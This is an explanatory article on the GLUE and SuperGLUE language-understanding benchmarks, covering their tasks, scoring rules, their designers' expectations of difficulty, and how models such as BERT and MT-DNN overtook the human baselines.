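# GLUE and SuperGLUE: how much headroom their designers expected and how fast models used it up

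## What do GLUE and SuperGLUE test, and how are they scored?

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, and its successor SuperGLUE are collections of tests that measure how well computer programs handle written English. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind published GLUE in April 2018. Much the same group, now with Facebook AI Research, published SuperGLUE in May 2019. Each collection combines several existing tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or working out whom a pronoun refers to, and summarizes the results in a single score. The designers wanted the tests to stay difficult while researchers worked on them. Programs overtook the published estimate of human performance on GLUE after about 14 months, and on SuperGLUE after about 20.

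### Benchmarks, leaderboards and hidden answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and an agreed rule for marking them, so that different laboratories can compare results. Each task in GLUE and SuperGLUE has a training set, a smaller development set and a test set. Researchers train a system on the training set, where every example comes with its correct answer, or label. They check their choices on the development set and report the final result on the test set. The benchmark's website provides the test questions without labels. Teams upload their systems' predictions, and a script on the server marks them. A public leaderboard ranks the systems by score.

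Private test labels stop a team from training on the answers, but every returned score still reveals a little about the labels, and a team with unlimited attempts could keep its luckiest one. GLUE therefore allowed two submissions a day, and SuperGLUE allowed two a day and six a month. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) initially had never-published test labels for only four of its nine tasks.

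The systems that rose up these leaderboards learn in two stages. Pretraining trains a network on large amounts of unlabelled text, typically by having it predict words from the words around them. Fine-tuning then trains that network on the labelled examples of one task. The usual example is BERT, which Google researchers released in late 2018. To fine-tune it for SuperGLUE, the designers took a fresh copy of the pretrained network for each task, added a small classifier on top and ran through the training set at most ten times. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough for fine-tuning because the network learns most of its English during pretraining.

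### GLUE's nine tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues built GLUE from nine existing datasets, which they chose because these had been "implicitly agreed upon by the NLP community as challenging and interesting" (NLP is natural language processing). So at the start, the evidence that GLUE was hard consisted of each dataset's reputation in the field and the low scores of the systems that the designers tried.

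| Task | What the system must decide | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | accuracy and F1 |
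| STS-B | How similar in meaning are these sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy, on familiar and on new genres |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | 2,500 | accuracy |
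| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow once a noun replaces the pronoun? | 634 | accuracy |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the true "yes" cases that it finds). F1 suits tasks where one answer is much more common than the other.

Four of GLUE's nine tasks are, or were recast as, natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one text follows from another. In one example from RTE, the text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident". Reeve did have an accident, a fall from a horse in 1995, but nothing in the text implies it, so the correct label is "not entailment". A system that relies on knowledge of the accident instead of the text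 can get this wrong.

CoLA tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 example sentences from linguistics textbooks, articles and dissertations, and used the original author's judgment as the label wherever possible. For example, "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" is not. They left out sentences that break only prescriptive rules, such as the one against ending on a preposition. About 70 per cent of the sentences are acceptable, so a program that always answers "acceptable" would get 70 per cent accuracy. GLUE therefore scores CoLA by Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the answers are unrelated to the labels. GLUE multiplies this by 100, as it does its other metrics, so a CoLA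 score of 35 means a correlation of 0.35, not 35 per cent accuracy.

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences that each contain an ambiguous pronoun, designed so that resolving it takes everyday knowledge. In one item, Mark tells Pete many lies about himself, Pete puts them in his book, and the next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." "He" is Mark, because Mark lied. In GLUE's format, the system would be given the original text and the sentence "Pete should have been more truthful," and would have to answer that the second does not follow from the first.

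Recasting old datasets caused problems. The first release of QNLI had a flaw that let systems solve an easier problem than the intended one, and the designers replaced that release. WNLI's development set reuses sentences from the training set, often with the opposite label, so a system that memorises its training data does worse than chance. Two of the designers' baselines scored 9.9 per cent on it. On the test set, none of their baselines beat the 65.1 per cent that a system would get by always giving the more common answer.

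GLUE also includes a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples, which the designers wrote by editing real sentences to isolate phenomena such as double negation. The set is for analysis and does not count towards the score.

### How the designers chose SuperGLUE's tasks

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) put out a public call for *SuperGLUE* tasks and received about 30 proposals, which they judged against set criteria rather than by reputation alone. Most college-educated English speakers had to be able to do the task, which ruled out tasks based on medical notes or scientific papers. Each task also needed public training data, a usable licence, a fairly simple format and a metric that a machine can compute. These criteria removed many candidates, including QuAC, a set of question-and-answer dialogues whose format would have encouraged teams to build special-purpose systems.

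The designers then tested a simple BERT system and a group of briefly trained crowdworkers (non-experts paid online to label examples) on each remaining task, and kept the tasks on which the crowdworkers scored much higher. Headroom is the score taken as the ceiling, usually the human score, minus the best machine score on the same test. It can be negative. On PAWS-Wiki, where the task is to judge whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, BERT reached 91.9 per cent accuracy and the crowdworkers 84, so the headroom was −7.9 points and the designers dropped the task.

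The appendix on excluded tasks is the best record of where the bar lay:

- Query Well-Formedness, which concerns whether a search query is a proper question, left 6.1 points (82.3 for BERT, 88.4 for people), and the designers called that gap smaller than they "were willing to tolerate".
- GAP, a pronoun task, left 3.9 points of F1 (91.0 against 94.9).
- A simplified version of Ultra-Fine Entity Typing, in which the worker says whether a tag fits a phrase, left 5.2 (55.0 against 60.2).
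- On Quora Insincere Questions BERT edged ahead, 67.2 to 66.7.

These tasks all had a small gap between human and machine scores, but they failed for different reasons. GAP was easy for both people and machines. Insincere Questions was hard for both, or at least hard to explain to a crowdworker in a page of instructions, and the designers conceded that their human scores depended on how clear those instructions were. A small gap can therefore mean either that machines have mastered a task or that people have not been taught to do it.

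The final list of SuperGLUE tasks took some months to settle. The first draft has results for six tasks, as does the version described in the reviews of *SuperGLUE* (2019) for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. BoolQ and ReCoRD were added before the final paper. Early accounts that give a gap of 20 points rather than 18 refer to the six-task version.

| Task | What the system must decide | Training examples | Metric |
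|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to this search question yes or no, given a Wikipedia passage? | 9,427 | accuracy |
| CB | Is the writer committed to the truth of a clause inside the text? | 250 | accuracy and F1 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect? | 400 | accuracy |
| MultiRC | Which of the listed answers to a question about a paragraph are true? | 5,100 | F1 and exact match |
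| ReCoRD | Which name from a news article fills the blank? | 101,000 | F1 and exact match |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two contexts? | 6,000 | accuracy |
| WSC | Does the marked pronoun refer to the marked noun? | 554 | accuracy |

RTE carries over from GLUE unchanged. WSC is also a Winograd task, like GLUE's WNLI, but it is no longer framed as inference. The system receives the sentence about Mark and Pete with "Pete" and "He" marked, and predicts whether they refer to the same person. The designers also removed the overlap between training and development sentences that had led to perverse results on WNLI.

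Some of the newer formats in SuperGLUE require more reading than anything in GLUE. In one MultiRC paragraph, Susan invites five friends to a party, one of whom is ill, and all five later turn up. To answer whether the sick friend recovered, a system must combine two distant sentences. Other items are very short. WiC pairs "Room and board" with "He nailed boards across the windows", and COPA gives "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and offers the rising sun or the cut grass as the cause. Only ReCoRD has more than 10,000 training examples, and three of SuperGLUE's eight tasks have fewer than 1,000, so a system with no prior knowledge of English has little to learn from.

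It is harder to say what the eight tasks have in common. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether there was any deeper reason for choosing them than that they were "more difficult". Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues had more or less answered this in their first draft. They avoided listing the skills that make up understanding, and instead took any task that mainly needs language understanding to solve, trusting that this would produce variety. In practice, then, "language understanding" on these leaderboards means the ability to do well on this particular set of tasks.

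### From task scores to one number

Both suites use the same scoring rule. Where a task has two metrics, average them first to get one task score. Then average the task scores, each with equal weight. For a suite of $T$ tasks, where task $t$ has $M_t$ metrics with values $s_{t,m}$ on a scale of 100, the benchmark score is

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t} s_{t,m}\right).$$

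The SuperGLUE paper's results can serve as a worked example of the scoring. Its strongest baseline is BERT++, which is BERT with an extra round of training, for four of the tasks, on a related dataset before fine-tuning (for BoolQ, CB and RTE, that dataset was MNLI, from GLUE). Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues report the metric values below; the task scores and gaps are calculated from them.

| Task | BERT++ metrics | BERT++ task score | Human task score | Gap |
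|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 10.0 |
| CB | 84.7 and 90.4 | 87.55 | 97.35 | 9.8 |
| COPA | 73.8 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 26.2 |
| MultiRC | 70.0 and 24.1 | 47.05 | 66.85 | 19.8 |
| ReCoRD | 72.0 and 71.3 | 71.65 | 91.5 | 19.85 |
| RTE | 79.0 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 14.6 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 10.5 |
| WSC | 64.3 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 35.7 |
| Average | | 71.5 | 89.8 | 18.3 |

BERT++'s scores on the eight SuperGLUE tasks add up to 571.85, an average of 71.5. The human scores add up to 718.3, an average of 89.8. SuperGLUE's headroom over this baseline at launch was therefore 18.3 points.

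MultiRC shows why the ceiling is so far below 100. Exact match gives credit for a question only if every candidate answer is marked correctly, which people managed for 51.9 per cent of questions. Averaging that with their F1 of 81.8 gives a human task score of about 67.

SuperGLUE weights its tasks equally because its designers said they had no fair criterion for weighting them otherwise. This gives small tasks a large influence on the overall score. WSC has 146 test questions and BoolQ has 3,245, so one correct answer adds nearly 0.09 points to the benchmark score on WSC and about 0.004 on BoolQ. WSC and COPA, two of the three tasks with the least training data, together account for 7.7 of the 18.3 points of headroom. On WSC, BERT++ scored slightly below the 65.1 that a program gets by always answering "no", so most of a model's early progress on that task would come from learning to do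 it at all.

GLUE's human score was published after the suite. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers brief training and took the majority answer of five, which produced an average score of 87.1. SuperGLUE had a human score of 89.8 from the start, obtained by a similar method for the tasks that lacked an earlier estimate.

A test is saturated when the top scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones, which can happen while some headroom remains. Wang, Singh and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, when they criticised an earlier collection for including tasks "so close to being solved" that results on them were uninformative. Saturation is a matter of judgement because no fixed number of points marks the threshold, which depends on the size of the test and the quality of its labels. WSC, for instance, has 146 questions.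 A system with a true accuracy of 90 per cent will often score anywhere from 85 to 95 on it by chance, so two systems three points apart may be equally accurate.

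## What did the designers say they expected?

The designers wrote several times that they expected both suites to be hard for the systems of the day, but neither paper's main text estimates how long that would last. The closest they came to a date was a remark in the first version of the SuperGLUE paper, from May 2019, that human-level understanding was unlikely "any time soon". Their other written expectations concern how badly systems did at the time, or what kind of research was needed to improve them.

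A difficulty claim ("no current system can do this") describes the present, so a better system next month does not make it false. A requirement forecast names something that progress will depend on, such as a new way of training, and is wrong if scores rise without it. A time forecast gives a date or a span, and is wrong if scores reach the predicted level earlier or later than that. Readers can mistake a difficulty claim for a time forecast, since "beyond current methods" can suggest a long wait.

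### GLUE, April to September 2018

In their strongest statement about GLUE, Wang and colleagues wrote that solving it was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". Quanta Magazine's October 2019 article *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* dates this sentence to the April 2018 paper, but it first appears in the September 2018 revision. The April version concluded only that no existing model did much better than the simple method of training a separate model for each task, so nobody yet knew how to design a general-purpose system. The sentence had therefore been public for a few weeks, rather than six months, when Google released BERT in October 2018.

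That description was accurate for the systems the designers had run. The best of these averaged 69.0. It used ELMo, a pretraining method from early 2018 that represents each word according to the sentence around it, and trained on all nine tasks together. No baseline scored above 61.7 per cent on RTE, where guessing gives about 50, or above 35.0 on CoLA. But "current" was already slightly out of date. OpenAI's GPT, another pretrained network, had scored 72.8 in June and was missing from the September results table.

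GLUE launched without a human score for its nine tasks, so "solving GLUE" did not mean reaching any particular score. The human score of 87.1 was added only in February 2019, after BERT. Until then, the designers had measured human performance only on the diagnostic set, where six language-processing researchers labelled 100 examples and averaged 0.80 on a three-label version of the Matthews correlation. The best baseline scored 0.28.

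One diagnostic pair illustrates what the baselines were missing. "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse is not true. On double negations like this, the designers' simplest network scored 0.04, hardly better than guessing, and adding ELMo raised that to 0.42.

GLUE's headroom over the designers' best system was about 18 points (87.1 for humans minus 69.0), but the designers could not have known this in September 2018 because the human score came later. SuperGLUE had almost exactly the same headroom at launch.

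Several GLUE tasks have little training data, so the benchmark's designers reasoned that a system could do well on those only by using what it had learned elsewhere. They wrote that good performance "should require a model to share substantial knowledge" across all the tasks, and they expected the small tasks to eventually make using an independent model for each task "uncompetitive".

Their own results partly supported this. Training their best architecture on all nine tasks at once, instead of one at a time, raised its average score from 64.8 to 69.0 and its RTE accuracy from 50.4 to 61.2, but lowered its CoLA score from 35.0 to 18.9. On STS-B, the sentence-similarity task, a network that other researchers had pretrained on different data beat every system the designers trained on GLUE's tasks. They took this to mean that solving STS-B would need data from outside the suite, and concluded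 that training on auxiliary tasks (tasks other than the one under test) seemed "necessary and promising".

BERT supports the forecast on some readings but not others. Fine-tuning BERT separately for each task produces one model per task, but all of those models share the same pretraining. A later version of the GLUE paper narrowed the prediction to separate models with no pretraining or other outside knowledge, and that version is hard to dispute. By October 2019, according to Quanta Magazine, systems that used or extended BERT held nearly every place on the leaderboard.

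### SuperGLUE, May to July 2019

After the SuperGLUE paper's first release, models passed GLUE's human score, and Wang and colleagues then revised the paper's wording.

| | First version, May 2019 | Later version, with GLUE scores to early July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best GLUE score against the human 87.1 | 3.3 points below | 1.3 points above |
| Overall gap on SuperGLUE | "not massive", but "challenging to close" | "challenging to close" |
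| Gap on RTE | "difficult to close" | "difficult to close" |
| Gap on Winograd schemas | no forecast | "relatively difficult to close" |
| What progress should need | no mention of "substantive innovations" | "substantive innovations" in several areas |
| Time | human-level understanding unlikely "any time soon" | no forecast |

After models used up GLUE's headroom, the designers added forecasts about difficulty and dropped their one phrase about time.

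The gap on RTE is the easiest of these to check because both suites include the task. Accuracy had risen from about 56 per cent at GLUE's launch to 86.3, and people scored 93.6. The designers described the remaining gap as nearly eight points (7.3 by their own figures) and expected it to be difficult to close. They gave no argument for this, and the trend they had just reported suggests otherwise, since systems had closed about four-fifths of the original gap in little more than a year. The last few points may still be the hardest to gain, as the remaining examples may be the subtlest or the worst labelled.

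The designers expected the remaining gap of five or six points between models and people on WNLI, GLUE's Winograd schema task, to be relatively difficult to close. For most of GLUE's life nobody had made substantial progress on the task, and many teams submitted the more common answer for every question. Then, within a few months, several groups found that they could generate extra training examples with simple rules, and accuracy reached 90.4 per cent, compared with about 96 for people.

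That result seems hard to reconcile with the headline gap. The designers' BERT++ baseline scored only 64.3 on WSC, while other researchers had already reached 90.4 on GLUE's version of the same problem. The two test sets are the same size, and both draw on fiction. The SuperGLUE paper also includes outside results that beat BERT++ on five more tasks. On COPA, for example, the outside result was 84.4 and BERT++ scored 73.8.

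Using the best figure that the paper mentions for each task raises the average from 71.5 to 77.5 and shrinks the headroom from 18.3 points to 12.3. This method is generous, because no single system had achieved that average and the Winograd figure comes from a different format. Still, it suggests that the field as a whole was about a third closer to the human score than the baseline implied.

The designers said they expected the gaps to be challenging because human scores were so high. Humans scored perfectly on WSC and COPA and, they wrote, in the mid-to-high 90s on three other tasks, though in their results table only CB of the other six tasks reaches that range. High human scores are evidence that models have room to improve and that the labels are clean enough for people to agree on, but they don't show how fast models will improve.

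Some gap between BERT and people was also certain at launch, because the designers had dropped the tasks on which BERT came close to human performance. The size of that gap therefore mostly reflects the selection rule and is of little use for predicting how well the next system would do.

The designers' forecast of what progress would require is their most ambitious statement and the hardest to check. They wrote that significant progress on SuperGLUE "should require substantive innovations" in areas that included learning from few examples, transfer between tasks and self-supervised learning (which includes BERT's kind of pretraining). In the conclusion they asked only for "further progress" in much the same areas. If someone matched human performance on SuperGLUE by training a much larger BERT on much more text, that would count as further progress in self-supervised learning, but it is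 debatable whether it would count as a substantive innovation, and the designers offered no way to decide. They knew that both scale and new methods could raise scores, since they credited GLUE's rise to larger models, more computing power and more data as well as to new architectures.

The designers did have evidence that pretraining was missing something. By mid-2019 the best systems had reached 0.42 on GLUE's diagnostic set, about half the human score of 0.80, and on some linguistic phenomena they scored at or below chance. One weakness was inference under negation. If nobody has considered the timing of a meeting, then nobody has set it, but the reverse does not follow. In the GLUE experiments, the designers had found that networks with attention (a mechanism for comparing words across the two sentences) detected the relation between such words but got the direction of the inference wrong.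 They thought many such details of meaning remained difficult to extract "without the right kind of supervision". This is a reasonable argument that pretrained systems did not yet understand English well, but a weaker one about the SuperGLUE score, which does not include the diagnostic set.

None of this amounts to a time forecast, although the paper contained most of what a crude one needs. If $H$ is the human score, $b$ the best machine score and $r$ the number of points gained per month, the time left is roughly

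$$T \approx \frac{H-b}{r}.$$

The designers reported that GLUE scores had risen from 66.5, for a system using ELMo, to 88.4 in July 2019. That is about 22 points in the 14 months after GLUE's launch, or 1.6 a month. At that rate, models would have used up SuperGLUE's 18.3 points of headroom in about a year.

SuperGLUE lasted about 20 months, so an estimate based on GLUE's rate of progress would have been too short. The designers had good reason to distrust such an estimate, because they had picked tasks that were hard for the methods that had raised GLUE scores. But they did not suggest a slower rate, so readers of the paper could not tell whether "challenging to close" meant one year or ten.

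### What Bowman remembered

Samuel Bowman, the computational linguist at New York University who came up with GLUE, described his earlier expectations to Quanta Magazine in October 2019. His account fills in some of what the papers leave out, but five systems had already passed the human score on GLUE by then, and it is hard to remember an expectation accurately once you know the outcome.

The magazine's reporter wrote, without quoting Bowman directly, that after GPT's result in June 2018 he still assumed the field had a long way to go before any system could approach human performance. Bowman said BERT's scores on many of the tasks came close to "what we thought would be the limit", and recalled that the general reaction in the field was incredulity.

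He did not say what the limit was, or whether he meant human performance or the point at which label errors prevent further gains. BERT's overall score of 80.5 was 6.6 points below the later human score of 87.1. If 80.5 looked close to the limit, even if only on many of the tasks, the designers' informal ceiling may have been lower than the human score.

The two memories are then easy to reconcile. In June, GPT was 14.3 points below the eventual human score, which Bowman apparently considered a large gap, and by October BERT had closed more than half of it. On this reading, he misjudged the speed of progress more than the size of the gap. The September 2018 revision fits his account, since its authors still called GLUE beyond current methods three months after GPT, but it doesn't confirm that he expected a long wait.

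Bowman had already seen one of his own tests lose headroom. This was SNLI, a set of about 500,000 inference examples that he built at Stanford with Chris Potts, one of his doctoral advisers, and other colleagues. In an interview with Potts (2023, *Podcast episode*), Bowman recalled that neural networks at first only tied with a conventional statistical model on SNLI. Better networks began to appear within a few months, and eventually they came near the team's guess at human accuracy. He remembered being struck by how high a system could score when it "didn't actually feel that impressive" as a language tool.

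Bowman and his colleagues then built MultiNLI, which is one of GLUE's nine tasks under the name MNLI, hoping it would be more demanding. They took text from ten genres and kept five of them out of the training data, so that a system that had learned only the quirks of its training genres would do worse on the others. To Bowman's surprise, systems did about as well on the new genres as on the familiar ones. In the GLUE paper, the best baseline likewise scored 75.6 on familiar genres and 75.9 on new ones.

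Bowman spoke to Quanta Magazine about SuperGLUE before any system had passed its human score. He compared language tests to chess, which had "felt like a serious test of intelligence" until people worked out how to write a chess program. He said the goal now was to keep coming up with harder problems and to keep solving them. He seems to have expected models to use up SuperGLUE's headroom as they had GLUE's, though he did not say when.

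## How did models pass the human score on GLUE?

The first system to beat the human score on GLUE was MT-DNN, a variant of BERT from Microsoft. It reached 87.6 on June 6, 2019, half a point above the crowdworkers' 87.1. GLUE was then about 14 months old, and the human score had been added to the leaderboard three to four months earlier, in February 2019.

| Date | System | Developer | GLUE score |
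|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2018 | Designers' best baseline, with ELMo | New York University and partners | 69.0 or 70.0 |
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 80.5 |
| February 2019 | Crowdworkers (human score) | New York University | 87.1 |
| May 24, 2019 | MT-DNN, nicknamed BigBird | Microsoft | 83.9 |
| June 6, 2019 | MT-DNN, improved | Microsoft | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | Carnegie Mellon University and Google | 88.4 |
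| August 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook and the University of Washington | at least 88.4 |
| Late 2019 | T5 | Google | 89.7 |
| After T5 | MT-DNN-SMART | Microsoft and partners | 89.9 |

The figure for RoBERTa is a lower bound. RoBERTa took first place in August, according to Quanta Magazine, so it must at least have matched XLNet. The table also leaves out some models that led only briefly. Bowman told the magazine that Microsoft and Alibaba were overtaking each other week by week in the spring of 2019.

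Microsoft reported the date when its model passed the human score, and published a snapshot of the leaderboard showing the next best system at 86.3. Synced's *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score* (2019), a news report from June 18, gives the same score of 87.6 for the model, although it misstates the human score as 85.1. Wang and colleagues, who designed GLUE, also accepted the result, writing in the SuperGLUE paper that recent models had "clearly surpassed" the human estimate.

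The top GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 87.6 when models passed the human score, an average of about 1.3 points a month, but the gains were uneven. It rose 7.7 points in the four months between GPT and BERT, and only 3.4 in the next seven months. Someone looking at the leaderboard in mid-May could reasonably have thought that progress was slowing. The top score then rose 3.7 points in the 13 days between May 24 and June 6.

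### Why published figures differ

Sources differ slightly on the best model score when GLUE launched. The September 2018 revision of the GLUE paper by Wang and colleagues gives 69.0 for the designers' best system, and the February 2019 revision gives 70.0. Nangia and Bowman also use 70.0 as the launch score in *Human vs. Muppet*. Between the two revisions, the designers replaced the flawed first release of QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. That probably explains the difference.

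The change of QNLI test set is probably too small to explain how models passed the human score. GLUE averages nine tasks, so a nine-point gain on one task raises the overall score by one point. When Nangia and Bowman compared the two QNLI test sets, the larger version of BERT scored only 1.6 points higher on the new one, which adds less than 0.2 points to the GLUE score. The designers most likely also retrained their systems.

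The SuperGLUE paper measures later progress from a lower starting point, the 66.5 scored by an ELMo-based model. This seems to be a different baseline rather than a correction, since it is close to the 66.2 that a simpler network, with ELMo but without attention, scored in September 2018 when the designers trained it separately on each task.

BERT's reported score also varies, from 80.5 in most accounts to 80.2 in the SuperGLUE paper. The new QNLI release cannot explain this difference, because it would have raised BERT's score to about 80.7. The nine task scores that Nangia and Bowman list for BERT average 80.5, so that is the safer figure.

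### What GPT and BERT changed

The designers' simplest baseline encoded the two sentences of a pair separately, each as a list of numbers, $u$ and $v$. A small classifier then received $u$, $v$, their absolute difference $|u-v|$ and their entry-by-entry product. The network therefore had to summarize each sentence without any information from the other. Stronger baselines added attention between the sentences or used ELMo to represent the words. But ELMo supplied only the input to the layers that combined the words and compared the sentences. Those layers still learned from GLUE's own training data, which for some tasks meant a few thousand examples or fewer.

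OpenAI's GPT kept the whole pretrained network and fine-tuned it on each task. Bowman pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* that it was also the first system of this kind to use a transformer. Earlier networks mostly processed text one word at a time, while a transformer processes the words in parallel. Each of its layers uses attention to weight the other words by how much they matter for interpreting a given word. In "a dog bites the man", it can link "bites" to "dog" as its subject and to "man" as its object, and mostly ignore "the".

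GPT's pretraining task was to predict the next word. For a text with words $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$, training adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

OpenAI trained GPT in this way for a month on nearly a billion words from 11,038 digital books, Quanta Magazine reported.

Training a network to predict the next word has a drawback for a reading test, because the network can use only the words to the left. Otherwise its input could include the word it is supposed to predict. In "The bank was steep and muddy", it has to represent "bank" without using "steep and muddy", the words that suggest a river. A person labeling the sentence for GLUE can read all of it before deciding.

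BERT's pretraining removes this restriction. The training program hides some randomly chosen words, and the network predicts them from everything that remains visible on both sides. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, training maximizes

$$\sum_{i \in M} \log P(w_i \mid \text{all words outside } M).$$

The network must use the words after the gap to fill in "The ___ was steep and muddy". BERT's second pretraining task was to judge whether one passage followed another.

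Fine-tuning BERT on a GLUE task requires adding little more than a classifier, which takes the network's output at a marker token as its input. Training adjusts the classifier and the network together. For a sentence pair, BERT receives both sentences as one input with a separator between them, so attention can compare their words in every layer.

Omer Levy, a Facebook researcher and one of GLUE's designers, told Quanta Magazine that BERT combined a pretrained language model, attention and reading in both directions. All three existed before October 2018, but nobody had put them together so effectively.

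An experiment in *Human vs. Muppet* shows how much of the result came from pretraining. Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT again with a cap on the number of labelled examples for each task:

| Labelled examples per task | BERT's GLUE score |
|---|---|
| up to 500 | 68.5 |
| up to 1,000 | 70.7 |
| up to 5,000 | 75.8 |
| all | 80.5 |

BERT nearly matched the designers' best baseline from September 2018 using at most 500 examples per task, though the baseline was trained on the full training sets. This is good evidence that BERT already had a lot of useful knowledge of English before it was trained on the GLUE tasks. Using all the labelled examples still added another 12 points.

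The number of training examples mattered more on some tasks than on others. On QNLI, BERT scored 85.7 with 500 examples and 92.7 with all of them. On MNLI, the inference task with ten genres, the same increase raised its score from about 62 to about 86. Nangia and Bowman suggested that the tasks differed partly because QNLI's sentences come from Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's pretraining text.

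### How MT-DNN shared what it learned

Microsoft's researchers started from BERT and changed the fine-tuning. Their Multi-Task Deep Neural Network (MT-DNN) has one set of lower layers shared by several tasks and a small top layer for each task, rather than nine separately fine-tuned copies. Each training step runs a batch of examples from one task through the shared layers and that task's top layer, then adjusts both based on the errors. What the shared layers learn from one task is then available to the others.

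Nangia and Bowman nicknamed this system BigBird, following a habit of naming models after *Sesame Street* characters. It is unrelated to the BigBird model that Google later released. The task scores below come from Nangia and Bowman's paper, except for T5's, which come from *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark*, a web page by some of the researchers behind MT-DNN-SMART. For tasks with two metrics, the table shows the average.

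| Task | Human | BERT | MT-DNN, May 2019 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | 70.8 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 97.1 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 92.3 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 91.9 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 96.7 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 92.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 93.2 |
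| Average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

Summed across GLUE's tasks, MT-DNN scored 30 points higher than BERT, and 15 of those points came from RTE. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, while MNLI requires much the same judgment and has 393,000. Nangia and Bowman thought MT-DNN probably improved on RTE because it trained on both tasks, so the MNLI examples could make up for the shortage in RTE.

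The SuperGLUE results indicate that much of MT-DNN's gain on RTE came from the labels of related tasks, whether the model trained on them before RTE or alongside it. When SuperGLUE's designers trained BERT on MNLI and then on RTE, its RTE accuracy rose from 71.6 to 79.0. That is about half of MT-DNN's gain, achieved without joint training.

This result was close to what GLUE's designers had hoped for in 2018, when they predicted that tasks with little data would favour systems that share knowledge across the suite. It was less impressive as a sign of general ability, because MNLI and RTE are nearly the same task, so training on one helps with the other. On QQP, which already had 364,000 examples, MT-DNN improved on BERT by half a point.

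Some of the other gains are smaller than they look. On QNLI, MT-DNN scored 95.8 on the new test set, while BERT scored 92.7 on the old one. BERT scored 1.6 points higher on the new set, so about half of the apparent improvement came from the change of test set.

By early April 2019, MT-DNN was second on the leaderboard, behind only the human score, according to Synced. The team had also published work on knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another, often larger, system. But MT-DNN had made no progress on WNLI by late May. The June entry was an ensemble, which combined the predictions of several trained networks.

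### How WNLI gave way

Microsoft illustrated WNLI, GLUE's Winograd task, with a well-known example in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Since a single verb changes the answer, simple word associations give a system little help.

A system that always answers "not entailment" gets 95 of the 146 test questions right, or 65.1 per cent. BERT and the May version of MT-DNN both got that score, and no system on the leaderboard had done better by late May 2019.

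Several research teams concluded that something was wrong with the WNLI task, and BERT's developers left out what they called "the problematic WNLI set". Nangia and Bowman disagreed. Their crowdworkers scored 95.9 per cent on it, one of the highest human results in GLUE, so people clearly understood the task. The two researchers argued that neural networks had a real weakness on tasks with little training data and no simple cues.

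WNLI's questions were sound, but its development set was misleading, and a team that used it to check progress could easily decide that the task was impossible. Always guessing the most common label was then a sensible choice for anyone who wanted a good benchmark score.

Nangia and Bowman recorded this stalemate on May 24. Thirteen days later, Microsoft had 89.0 per cent.

Microsoft attributed the gain to a new way of posing the question. In GLUE's format, a system judges one completed sentence at a time, such as one saying that the councilmen feared violence. Microsoft's network instead measured how similar in meaning the pronoun was to each noun it might refer to. If the pronoun in its context is closer to "councilmen" than to "demonstrators", the system can answer yes for the first and no for the second. Comparing the candidates is easier than judging each completed sentence on its own.

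Wang and colleagues instead credited data augmentation, which means using rules to generate extra training examples. They cited the Microsoft team and a 2019 paper by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A rule might, for example, take a sentence that mentions the same noun twice, blank out the second mention and ask which noun in the sentence belongs there. Ordinary text contains many such sentences, and the removed noun is the answer, so a program can add a very large number of examples to the original 634 without anyone being paid to write them.

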